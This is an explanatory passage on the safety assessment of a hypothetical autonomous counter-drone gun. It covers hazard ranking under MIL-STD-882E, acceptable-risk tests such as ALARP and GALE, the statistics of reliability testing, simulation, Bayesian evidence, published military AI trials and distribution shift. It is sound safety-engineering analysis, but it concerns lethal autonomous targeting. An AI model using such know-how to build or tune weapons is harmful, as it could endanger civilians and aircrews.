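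The American definition of a mishap covers deaths among the base's own staff, allied aircrews and civilians alike. Until recently, though, the standard's foreword focused mainly on protecting personnel and equipment. As of June 2026 the current text was the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is the 2012 edition with amendments called Change 1. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction that programmes include requirements for reducing it. The plan behind the change suggested design features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a full revision still needed approval.

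The new definition of civilian harm does not require the harm to be unintentional, so it can include deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted when ordering an attack. Such deaths are hard to describe as a "mishap". The gun's team should list every foreseeable way of hurting civilians and leave the question of which ones are lawful to the weapon review. The list should exclude enemy fighters, although JSP 936 requires a team to assess the ethics of how people are treated, including the targets of military action.

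The MOD's *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), guidance for the teams that buy British defence equipment, notes that a defensive system may also endanger people by failing to act when under attack. If the safety targets for action and inaction conflict, the team should agree a reasonable balance after consulting the project's safety panel. The American definition of a mishap fits the hazard of inaction less well, because the enemy intends the deaths.

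The gun's team lists five hazards and rates each on the American scale before counting any safeguards.

| Hazard | Who could be hurt | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The software holds a crewed aircraft as a confirmed target | Friendly, allied or civilian fliers | Catastrophic | Occasional | High |
| 2. The gun keeps firing while an aircraft crosses behind a real drone | The same people | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious |
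| 3. Shells or wreckage come down outside the cleared ground | Civilians and base staff | Catastrophic | Occasional | High |
| 4. The barrel can move during maintenance | Technicians | Critical | Occasional | Serious |
| 5. The gun does not fire at an armed drone | Everyone on the base | Catastrophic | Probable | High |

### Ranking the hazards

MIL-STD-882E has four grades of severity for mishaps. A "catastrophic" mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers results such as a permanent partial disability, and "marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser ones. Probability runs from "frequent" through "probable", "occasional" and "remote" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. In the standard's risk matrix, the risk of a catastrophic mishap is high if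 its probability is at least occasional, serious if remote and medium if improbable. The risk falls below medium only if the hazard is eliminated.

The matrix helps programmes decide which hazards to work on first, but it is coarse when applied to a gun. Nearly everything that can go wrong with a gun can kill somebody, so most of its hazards fall into the same grade of severity. Shooting down a two-seat aircraft rates the same as shooting down an airliner. The grades of probability are also wide. The standard describes a remote event as unlikely but possible during the life of one item. Both a 14 per cent chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance over the gun's life could fit this description. The standard partly addresses this by requiring programmes to document any numbers they assign to the probability grades.

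Next, the team looks for ways to reduce each risk. Under the standard, the first choice is to remove the hazard by design, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, adding warnings, and finally using procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, teams should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. A mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at the runway approach is therefore preferable to telling the operator to watch for landing aircraft. Relying on the operator to press a stop button within four seconds also ranks near the bottom of this order.

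### Measuring how much control the software has

Under the Department of Defense standard, engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with the software's degree of control to determine how thoroughly they must examine the software. They may not rate software by severity and probability alone because, according to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data.

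| Control category | Meaning | Work required if an error could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls dangerous hardware, and no planned safeguard can step in before harm occurs | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | The same |
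| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Somebody or something else must complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in either case | The same without the code |
| 4. Influential | The software informs the operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

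MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 define "autonomous" differently. The gun selects its own targets, so the directive would treat it as an autonomous weapon system. Under MIL-STD-882E it might be in category 2, because the transponder check can stop a shot. If a helicopter's transponder is off, the check does nothing and category 1 fits better. The gun's team need not spend long choosing between the categories, since both require the same work when an error could kill.

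The choice of category matters more for decision-support systems. A programme could put a targeting aid in category 4 because a person makes the decision, and then skip all analysis of the aid's design and code. That would be too lenient if staff usually accept the aid's recommendations, as people with automation bias do. The category should reflect how people use the software in practice, which a team can check by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the staff reject.

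Learned components are a further problem because the table requires code analysis even for a neural network. If the team leaves a required task undone, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. A team could also review the code line by line, declare the task complete and learn almost nothing about the classifier. The risk owner would be more accurately informed if the team recorded the gap instead.

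### Three tests of acceptable risk

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition identifies who decides but sets no test for the decision. British practice offers three tests: a numerical limit, reduction of risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and performance at least equal to that of the system being replaced.

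A numerical limit needs a precise unit. British targets may state the probability of death per operating hour, per year or over the life of the equipment, and the choice affects how strict a limit looks. An earlier example allowed the gun one wrongful decision to fire in every 100,000 encounters with crewed aircraft. Suppose two of the base's 40 daily aircraft movements pass through the gun's arc and range while it is live, which makes 730 encounters a year. The gun would then wrongly decide to fire at a crewed aircraft about once in 137 years. The chance of at least one such decision in a 20-year service life would be about 14 per cent, which few commanders would accept next to a civil airfield.

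Suppose the risk owner instead allows one such decision, from any cause, in 10,000 years, or 7.3 million encounters. If the transponder check still catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the classifier may take a crewed aircraft for a drone once in 73,000 encounters, compared with once in 1,000 under the looser limit. If the team reserves half of the allowance for hazard 2, the classifier's limit falls to once in 146,000 encounters.

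The MOD advises caution with such figures. Teams can seldom show that a system has met its target, either during development or over its lifetime, so the target serves as a statement of expected performance and a baseline for the argument. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes limits for the risk to one person and for accidents that could kill many people at once. Where both limits apply, a system must meet both. They cover all the dangers a person faces at work over a year, so the gun may use only part of the allowance. Comparing each type of accident separately with the full limit would understate the total risk.

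Under **ALARP**, the team must consider whether it could reasonably do more, even if the gun already meets its limit. According to the MOD's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024), a team normally starts with the precautions that count as good practice for similar equipment, then compares costs and benefits if the answer is still unclear. Suppose a thermal camera costs £50,000 and would halve the number of wrongful decisions to fire, each of which would kill two people. At the looser limit, the camera would prevent about 0.15 deaths over 20 years, at a cost of £340,000 per death prevented, so the base should buy it. At the stricter limit, it would prevent 0.002 deaths, at £25 million each, and the base could probably decline.

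The American standard gives designers more discretion. It calls for reducing risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance, and designers may stop there even if the cost of reducing risk further would not be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

When a team weighs a precaution for a weapon, the MOD lets it count lost time and operational effects as well as money. Narrowing the gun's arc by ten degrees would cost almost nothing and protect some aircraft, but it would also give drones a safer route into the base. If the extra drones would kill more people than the change saved, ALARP would not require the narrower arc. But the estimate of deaths from drones depends on what the enemy does, and a team that wants to keep the wider arc can easily choose a high figure. The safety case should therefore show how the answer changes if attacks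 are ten times rarer than expected.

**Performance at least equal to what the system replaces** is called "Globally At Least Equivalent", or GALE. JSP 936 allows a team to use this criterion where the existing performance targets are acceptable. The directive's example is route planning for vehicles, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. The criterion is appealing because if soldiers already do a job with a known risk, a machine that does it at least as safely seems hard to refuse.

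Armed forces seldom know the human error rate, and JSP 936 does not explain how to measure it. GALE is most practical for route planning, since vehicles make thousands of journeys and units can count the crashes. Gun crews, by contrast, rarely fire at anything, and a near miss may never be reported. Suppose the base's records show that crews watched 600 friendly aircraft during exercises and never wrongly decided to fire. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 200, so the record is far too imprecise to compare with 1 in 100,000. Exercises also leave out the fear and exhaustion that cause mistakes in war.

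A team could test crews and the classifier on the same 2,000 recorded approaches, with the same four-second limit. This would be a useful comparison of how well they recognise aircraft, but it would not show how often a crew under attack holds its fire because something looks odd, or telephones the control tower to check. Crews who hold back when in doubt will shoot at fewer friendly aircraft but miss more drones, so the team has to compare both kinds of error.

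Comparing risk "globally" can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose that over ten years a human crew's missed drones would cause four deaths on the base, and its wrongful shots 0.03 deaths among people flying past. With the gun, missed drones would cause two deaths and wrongful shots, at the looser limit, about 0.15. The total falls from 4.03 to 2.15, so the gun passes a comparison of totals, but the risk to people flying past rises fivefold. Many of them are civilians who gain nothing from the gun. It is safer to use GALE as a supporting argument, apply it to each group separately, and let a numerical limit and ALARP determine whether the risk is acceptable. If the base had no air defence before, GALE does not apply because there is nothing to compare the gun with.

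### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

The top claim can be tested only if it identifies the system, the people to be protected and the amount of risk allowed. "The system is safe" identifies none of these. "The gun does not shoot at friendly aircraft" is clearer but allows no errors, so one mistake anywhere, in any weather, would disprove it, and no number of successful trials could establish it. Adding the operating conditions and a limit of one wrongful decision to fire in 7.3 million encounters makes the claim measurable, though it still covers only the first two hazards.

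After working through the other three, the team settles on this:

> When the gun is used within its written operating conditions, with version 3.2 of the classifier and one trained operator, the risk of unintended harm to friendly forces, allies and civilians stays within the limit set for each of its five hazards. The cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

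The limits stand beside the claim:

- **Hazards 1 and 2:** together, no more than one wrongful decision to fire at a crewed aircraft in 7.3 million encounters.
- **Hazard 3:** dangerous fragments land outside the cleared ground in no more than 1 in 10,000 engagements.
- **Hazard 4:** the barrel's motor has no power while a technician holds the maintenance key.
- **Hazard 5:** the gun engages at least 19 of every 20 attacking drones.

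The last limit rules out a gun that hardly ever fires.

Testers can use each limit to work out which results would count against the claim. A technician can check the maintenance key in an afternoon. For the first two hazards, a single wrongful decision to fire in a trial of 10,000 encounters would be strong evidence against the claim, because a gun that just met the limit would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of making one in that trial.

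## Showing reliability and how much testing it takes

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time or number of uses. A team using testing alone to show high reliability may need more trials than it could run in a century. Even a trial of 10,000 encounters without a mistake would do little to support the gun's top claim, since a gun a hundred times worse than the claimed limit would still achieve that result about seven times in eight.

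### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Suppose the gun's radar follows 200,000 harmless objects a year, mostly birds, and 50 hostile drones. The classifier wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of the harmless objects as hostile and correctly labels 95 per cent of the drones, so its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. In a year it produces 200 false "hostile" labels and, on average, 47.5 correct ones, so only about 19 per cent of its "hostile" labels are right.

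This happens because of the base rate, the share of tracks that really are hostile, which is 1 in 4,000 here. Even a small error rate on harmless tracks therefore produces more false hostile labels than there are drones. A program that labelled every track harmless would be 99.975 per cent accurate, more than the classifier, but it would miss every drone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams that test systems during development, gives a similar example. A program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless.

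The guidebook therefore adds two measures. Precision is the share of positive labels that are right, which is 19 per cent for the gun. Recall is the share of real positives that the system finds, which is 95 per cent. Developers can usually raise one by accepting a lower value for the other, by changing the confidence threshold above which the model labels something hostile. Some developers merge the two into a single score, F1, that gives them equal weight, but the Department of Defense points out that decision-makers in real missions seldom value them equally. It wants testers to ask the troops whether false alarms or missed threats matter more, and to check that the developers trained the model accordingly.

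Precision measured in a trial can also differ greatly from precision in the field. Suppose testers fly 1,000 drones past the gun and show it 1,000 harmless objects. The same classifier would label 950 drones and about one harmless object as hostile, so its precision would be 99.9 per cent. At the base, its precision is 19 per cent. If the enemy sent 5,000 drones a year instead of 50, precision there would be 96 per cent. The team should therefore report the rate of missed drones and the rate of false "hostile" labels separately, then calculate precision for the mix of tracks it expects.

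Even a separate false-label rate can hide the most serious mistakes. About 730 of the 200,000 harmless tracks are crewed aircraft passing through the gun's arc. A classifier that made one false "hostile" label a year would look excellent, but if that label always fell on a crewed aircraft, the error rate for those aircraft would be 1 in 730, which is 200 times the team's limit of 1 in 146,000. The team therefore needs to measure the error rate for crewed aircraft separately, in dedicated trials.

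The team must also decide whether to measure failures over time or per use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure per demand for a safety device that acts only when needed. For the gun, the team could limit failures per hour for the software that moves the barrel, and failures per aircraft for the transponder check. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions of use, calls for measuring how often a system performs unintended tasks, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI.

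If the base commander will tolerate one false "hostile" label a year, the false-label rate must be no higher than 1 in 200,000. At that rate, about 98 per cent of the "hostile" labels would be right.

### The zero-failure rule

The number of trials needed to support such a claim follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the highest failure probability that the claim allows. A system that fails with probability *p* gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants *n* to be large enough that a system this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

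(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so the team needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. The exact figures are 2,995 trials for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. For 5 in a million, the team needs about 600,000 trials.

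Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system at or beyond the limit would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing such a test. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit. To estimate that chance, an assessor also needs some view, formed before the test, of how good the system was likely to be.

| Invented claim about the gun | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them at one base |
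|---|---|---|---|
| It engages attacking drones | 1 in 20 attacks | 59 | 14 months |
| The classifier does not call a harmless track hostile | 1 in 200,000 tracks | About 600,000 | 3 years |
| The classifier does not take a crewed aircraft for a drone | 1 in 146,000 encounters | About 437,000 | 600 years |
| The whole gun does not wrongly decide to fire at a crewed aircraft | 1 in 7.3 million encounters | About 22 million | 30,000 years |

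The gun's team could test the claim about attacking drones in a few weeks on a range. The claims that protect aircrews are much harder to test because the limits are stricter and aircraft pass less often than birds. In an earlier example, the gun silently observed 7,200 aircraft movements over 180 days. If it made no mistakes, that trial would support a failure rate of about 1 in 2,400, about 60 times the classifier's limit.

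A failure during the trial raises the number of trials needed. The team must then add the probability of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none and compare the total with 5 per cent. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 4,740 trials with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The team must choose its plan in advance. If it plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then extends the trial to 4,740, a system exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

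Good systems can also fail the test. A classifier that errs once in 10,000 tracks is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it would make at least one mistake in 2,995 trials about a quarter of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of making no mistakes, a classifier would have to be about 58 times better than the limit. A project manager who plans only 2,995 trials is therefore relying on the system being much better than it needs to be.

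### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini gave the classic account of this problem for ordinary software. In their model, an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. By the same reasoning, an even chance of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

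The billion hours come from civil aviation, where regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing for such rare failures would take. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, testers running a single copy of the software would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

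Finding and fixing faults yields smaller gains in reliability as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures recorded while testers debugged a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers wait longer for each later fault and gain less by removing it. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

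Both papers are more than 30 years old, but their argument depends on how little information a test run without failures provides, and faster computers or better models do not change that. Butler and Finelli also found that combining separately written versions of a program would still require an impractical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that adding mathematical proofs and the developer's past record to the test results would only slightly raise the reliability that a team could demonstrate. Both papers leave open the possibility of building highly reliable software, but they show that a team that had done so might be unable to prove it before years of use.

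Like Britain's Military Aviation Authority, the Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter their outputs. Its guidebook advises testers to join projects early and to combine physical tests with mathematical methods. If a supplier won't let the government test the model by itself, the guidebook recommends testing the whole system for weaknesses typical of learned models, such as very poor worst-case performance. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) reports that a planned second edition of the guidebook will add generative AI.

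### What counts as a trial

The 3/*p* rule works only if the trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the odds for the next. Suppose the gun's camera takes 25 pictures a second. If the team counted each picture as a trial, it could film one helicopter for two minutes and claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the classifier recognises the helicopter in one picture, it will probably recognise it in the next, so the film is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

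*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts each software decision, not each sensor reading, as one trial, and accepts that even successive decisions are only roughly independent. The gun's tracks are also only roughly independent. If birds arrive in flocks of 20 and the classifier gets each flock entirely right or entirely wrong, 600,000 clean tracks amount to 30,000 independent trials. They support a false-label rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 200,000, so the base could have 20 false labels a year instead of one.

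The trials must also be representative of real use, which means that each kind of case must be as likely to come up in the test as in operation (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). Suppose the classifier misses 1 aircraft in 100 when the camera faces a low sun and none at other times. If 10 per cent of encounters at the base involve a low sun, it misses 1 in 1,000 overall. If the range trial took place mostly at midday, with a low sun in only 1 per cent of encounters, the classifier would have about a 74 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. It would then appear to have met a stricter limit than it had. Testers may choose difficult cases to find weaknesses, but they can't estimate an overall failure rate from such a trial without correcting for the mix. They also need separate evidence for unfamiliar conditions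 and for an enemy who picks the difficult cases on purpose.

The team must also know the right answer for every trial. Even if the supervisor cancels an engagement, the team must find out whether the target was a drone. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty in cars, where a safe outcome after emergency braking does not show that the braking was necessary. They also show why the log must record the type of each failure. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", all four could have been missed dangers. They found that even analysts who tried to use such a log cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

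Reusing test data undermines both conditions. Suppose the classifier makes three mistakes in the trial, and the developers add those three tracks to the training data and run the same trial again. A clean result shows that they corrected those mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle new tracks, because the test cases are no longer a fresh sample of what the gun will encounter. The problem can be harder to notice if developers never see the test data but keep submitting new versions until one passes. If each of 20 versions fails on one in 1,000 tracks and is tested on its own fresh set of 2,995, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Like AMLAS, the Department of Defense's manual requires a test set that developers never see, and it suggests enlarging that set over time. Testers should also record how many versions they have tried.

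A retrained classifier is a different system, so version 3.2's failure-free trials do not automatically count for version 3.3. If the team retrains every six weeks and each version needs 600,000 new tracks, it will never finish testing one version before the next one replaces it. The team needs a way to show that each version is reliable with fewer new trials.

### Simulation

A computer can present tracks to the classifier much faster than they arrive in real use. If each takes a tenth of a second, 600,000 take about 17 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that faster testing helps most for systems that rarely receive an input in real use, so it would help more with the gun's classifier, which receives a new track every two or three minutes, than with a flight control system that takes ten readings a second. Simulation also lets testers stage events that would be too dangerous or expensive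 in a live test, such as an airliner crossing behind a burning drone. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing, and wants investment in simulations to supplement it.

Simulated trials can be used only if the classifier fails in the simulator about as often as in reality, and for the same reasons. This is hard to show for rare failures. Suppose the team recreates 500 real tracks in the simulator and the classifier gives each one the same label it gave the real track. By the zero-failure rule, the simulated and real answers could still differ on up to 0.6 per cent of tracks, which is 1,200 times the false-label rate the team wants to demonstrate. A run of 600,000 simulated tracks with no false labels would then mainly show how the classifier behaves in the simulator.

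Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. A failure in the simulator gives the team something to check on the range, and even a crude model of glare can show which sun angles to test live. Jordan and Sparrow likewise recommend using simulation to plan live tests so that each yields as much information as possible, and to replace some of them. Replaying recordings of real tracks avoids many doubts about artificial images, but the team still needs a recording of each kind of case that matters.

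### Combining trials with earlier evidence

The 3/*p* rule uses only the results of the gun's trial, but the team may also have design reviews, results from similar classifiers and records of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The assessor uses it to judge how probable each failure rate is before the trial, then updates those probabilities with the trial results. But hardly anybody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and a poor choice can make the estimate far too optimistic.

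Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In an example from Salako and Zhao, the assessor is 75 per cent confident before testing that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The method considers every set of beliefs that fits the assessor's one statement and uses the set least favourable to the claim. After a clean trial, the least favourable belief is that the failure rate is either exactly 1 in 100,000, with 75 per cent probability, or just worse than 1 in 10,000, with 25 per cent. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence, ε the better failure rate and *b* the claimed limit, the confidence after *n* clean trials is:

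θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

With these numbers, confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 20,500 trials without a failure, compared with 29,956 under the zero-failure rule. Unlike the zero-failure rule's 95 per cent, this figure is the probability that the system meets the limit, given the assessor's starting belief.

The reduction in testing for the gun depends heavily on that belief. Suppose the limit is 5 false labels in a million and the team has some confidence that the true rate is ten times lower. If its initial confidence is 90 per cent, it needs about 166,000 clean tracks instead of the 600,000 required under the zero-failure rule. At 75 per cent it needs about 410,000, and at 50 per cent about 654,000. The last figure exceeds 600,000 because the method uses the worst case for everything the team has not justified.

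Researchers have applied the conservative method to driverless cars. Under the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as American drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which the conservative method needs only 69 million miles. But when the researchers assumed that the fleet had caused 43 deaths, every method they tried required a prohibitive number of miles to support the strict claims they examined.

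The assessor must be able to defend the evidence for the initial confidence, and should write that confidence down before seeing the trial results. Counting the same trial both toward the initial confidence and as new data would exaggerate the result. Earlier evidence must also be about a sufficiently similar system. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that past success with a development method can justify strong beliefs about a new system, since nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours can claim a typical failure-free time of a million hours only if they more or less believed it before testing.

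The method's results also depend on whether the assessor doubts that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao calculated that if the assessor thinks one result might make the same result more likely next time, confidence rises at first as trials without failures accumulate, but eventually falls. A very long run without failures starts to look more like a sign that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures than proof of a good system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also warns that assessors who ignore this possibility could be badly overconfident.

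Combining evidence is already Pentagon policy. In its manual, the department tells testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's own tests and simulation results. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman and Kerr (2023) report that their team developed Bayesian methods for pooling such data, as part of a project for the operational test office. Contractors' trials are often weaker evidence than they seem, because a contractor has good reason to test its product in conditions where it works.

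### Designing the system so that the AI matters less

The team can also change the gun so that the classifier doesn't have to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that didn't let anyone assume safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower risk, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

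Suppose the gun's team adds a conventional program that checks the radar echo for spinning rotors, which birds don't have, and that this check catches 99 of every 100 false "hostile" labels. Helicopters also have rotors, so the transponder check still has to protect them. The classifier can then make up to 5 false labels in 10,000 tracks, and only one a year will still get past both the classifier and the new check at the base. Showing that the classifier meets this limit takes about 6,000 clean tracks instead of 600,000. If the team can test the new check separately, it needs another 299 clean trials to show that the check lets through at most 1 false label in 100.

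The condition is that the check must work just as well on the tracks the classifier gets wrong. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs, but the calculation is invalid without independence. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and coincident errors were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is difficult for one version is likely to be difficult for another.

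For the gun, distant birds in heavy clutter might confuse both the camera and the radar. If the check caught only 80 of every 100 labels the classifier got wrong, the base would have 20 false labels a year instead of one. The team could measure the share caught directly by testing the check on 299 real classifier mistakes. But at 5 mistakes in 10,000 tracks, collecting them would take about 598,000 tracks, almost exactly as many as in the trial the team was trying to avoid.

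The reduction in testing therefore has to rest on an engineering argument that the two parts fail for different reasons. The argument is good for the transponder check, which uses a radio reply while the classifier uses a picture, so glare affects only the classifier. But both could still fail together, because crews may switch off their transponders on the same low, fast approaches that make a helicopter hard to recognise. The gun's operating conditions forbid autonomous fire when friendly transponders are off, but somebody has to enforce that rule. The operator is another possible check, but has only four seconds to act.

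Limiting when the gun may fire by itself also helps. If it is in autonomous mode for only a tenth of the year, it meets about 20,000 harmless tracks in that time. One false label a year is then a rate of 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 clean trials to show. If all 50 drones arrive during those periods, even the original classifier's "hostile" labels would be right about 70 per cent of the time. The limit works only if commanders keep to it, and a long campaign would put pressure on them to relax it.

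Of the methods for closing the gap, design changes can reduce testing the most, and engineers can inspect the reasons for expecting them to work. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces testing less but makes the assessor's assumptions explicit. Simulation gives the weakest support for claims about rare failures, although it may be the best way to discover them.

### Published results for military AI

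Armed forces publish few numerical test results for AI. The most detailed recent ones come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, which compare software with military staff at planning tasks. In DASH 2, in 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The Air Force described the software's accuracy as on par with that of people. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports a more cautious account from an Air Force general, who said that the tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took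 about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the tools' plans were workable.

The 6,000 solutions answer about 20 problems, so they are not independent trials. If the tool misinterprets a problem, it may produce hundreds of bad plans for it. As evidence of how the tool would handle a new problem, the experiment is closer to 20 trials than to 6,000.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British participants. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools for problems such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Staff had to add weather effects by hand because the simulation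 could not fully represent them.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real data. The company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing material so its software could read it. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

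The 97 per cent figure is also the score of the best of several tools, and the top score in a contest is usually partly due to luck. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says how many plans the judges scored, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If they scored 33 plans and rejected one, the true share of bad plans could be as high as 14 per cent. If they scored 1,000 and rejected 30, it would probably be no higher than about 4 per cent. Either way, the result supports developing the tool further but is far from the kind of evidence the gun would need.

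Public results for weapons and targeting are scarcer still. DroneXL (2026) describes a five-day test in California of a system US Africa Command is developing to block incoming drones with a wall of other drones. The testers sent a single drone and then a coordinated group against it. The command said the system tracked the threats and reacted faster than before, but did not release a confirmed number of interceptions. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operations data, and that it helped the United States strike thousands of targets early in the war with Iran. The Pentagon is not known to have published a current error rate for it.

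More data probably exist inside governments. In 2026, American testers first applied a joint task force's common standards for evaluating counter-drone systems. According to the U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*, all the armed services and the other agencies in the task force can use the results. A team with access could use them to justify its initial confidence in a new gun if the tested systems were similar enough to it and the records listed missed drones and false alarms separately.

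## Showing that the system copes with new conditions and with an enemy

A failure rate measured in a trial applies only to conditions like those of the trial. A learned model can do well there and badly elsewhere, because it may rely on a pattern that happens to hold in its training pictures. Suppose 99 per cent of the helicopter pictures in the gun's data have trees in the background, while the drones mostly appear against clear sky. The classifier could learn to treat trees as the sign of a helicopter. If it did, it would get 99 per cent of the helicopters right on test pictures from the same collection, but only 40 per cent at a coastal base where 60 per cent of helicopters appear against the sky.

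Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of change between training and use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, gives the example of a driverless vehicle whose software never learned the shape of a stop sign, so it might brake for anything in a certain shade of red. Changes in weather or terrain, a replacement camera, or a new enemy tactic can all cause a shift.

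Troops also find new uses for their weapons. American crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. An autonomous weapon has no operator to work out such techniques, so the Department of Defense expects that testers will have to show that the weapon can do the new task.

### Dividing the operating conditions into test cells

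To look for these weaknesses, the gun's team lists the factors that could affect performance and divides each into levels. A test cell is one combination of levels.

| Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|
| Object | Quadcopter, fixed-wing drone, helicopter, light aircraft |
| Direction of flight | Towards the gun, diagonal, across, away |
| Sun | Behind cloud, high, low behind the camera, low in front of it |
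| Visibility | 3–5 km, 5–10 km, 10–20 km, over 20 km |
| Background | Clear sky, cloud, trees, buildings |
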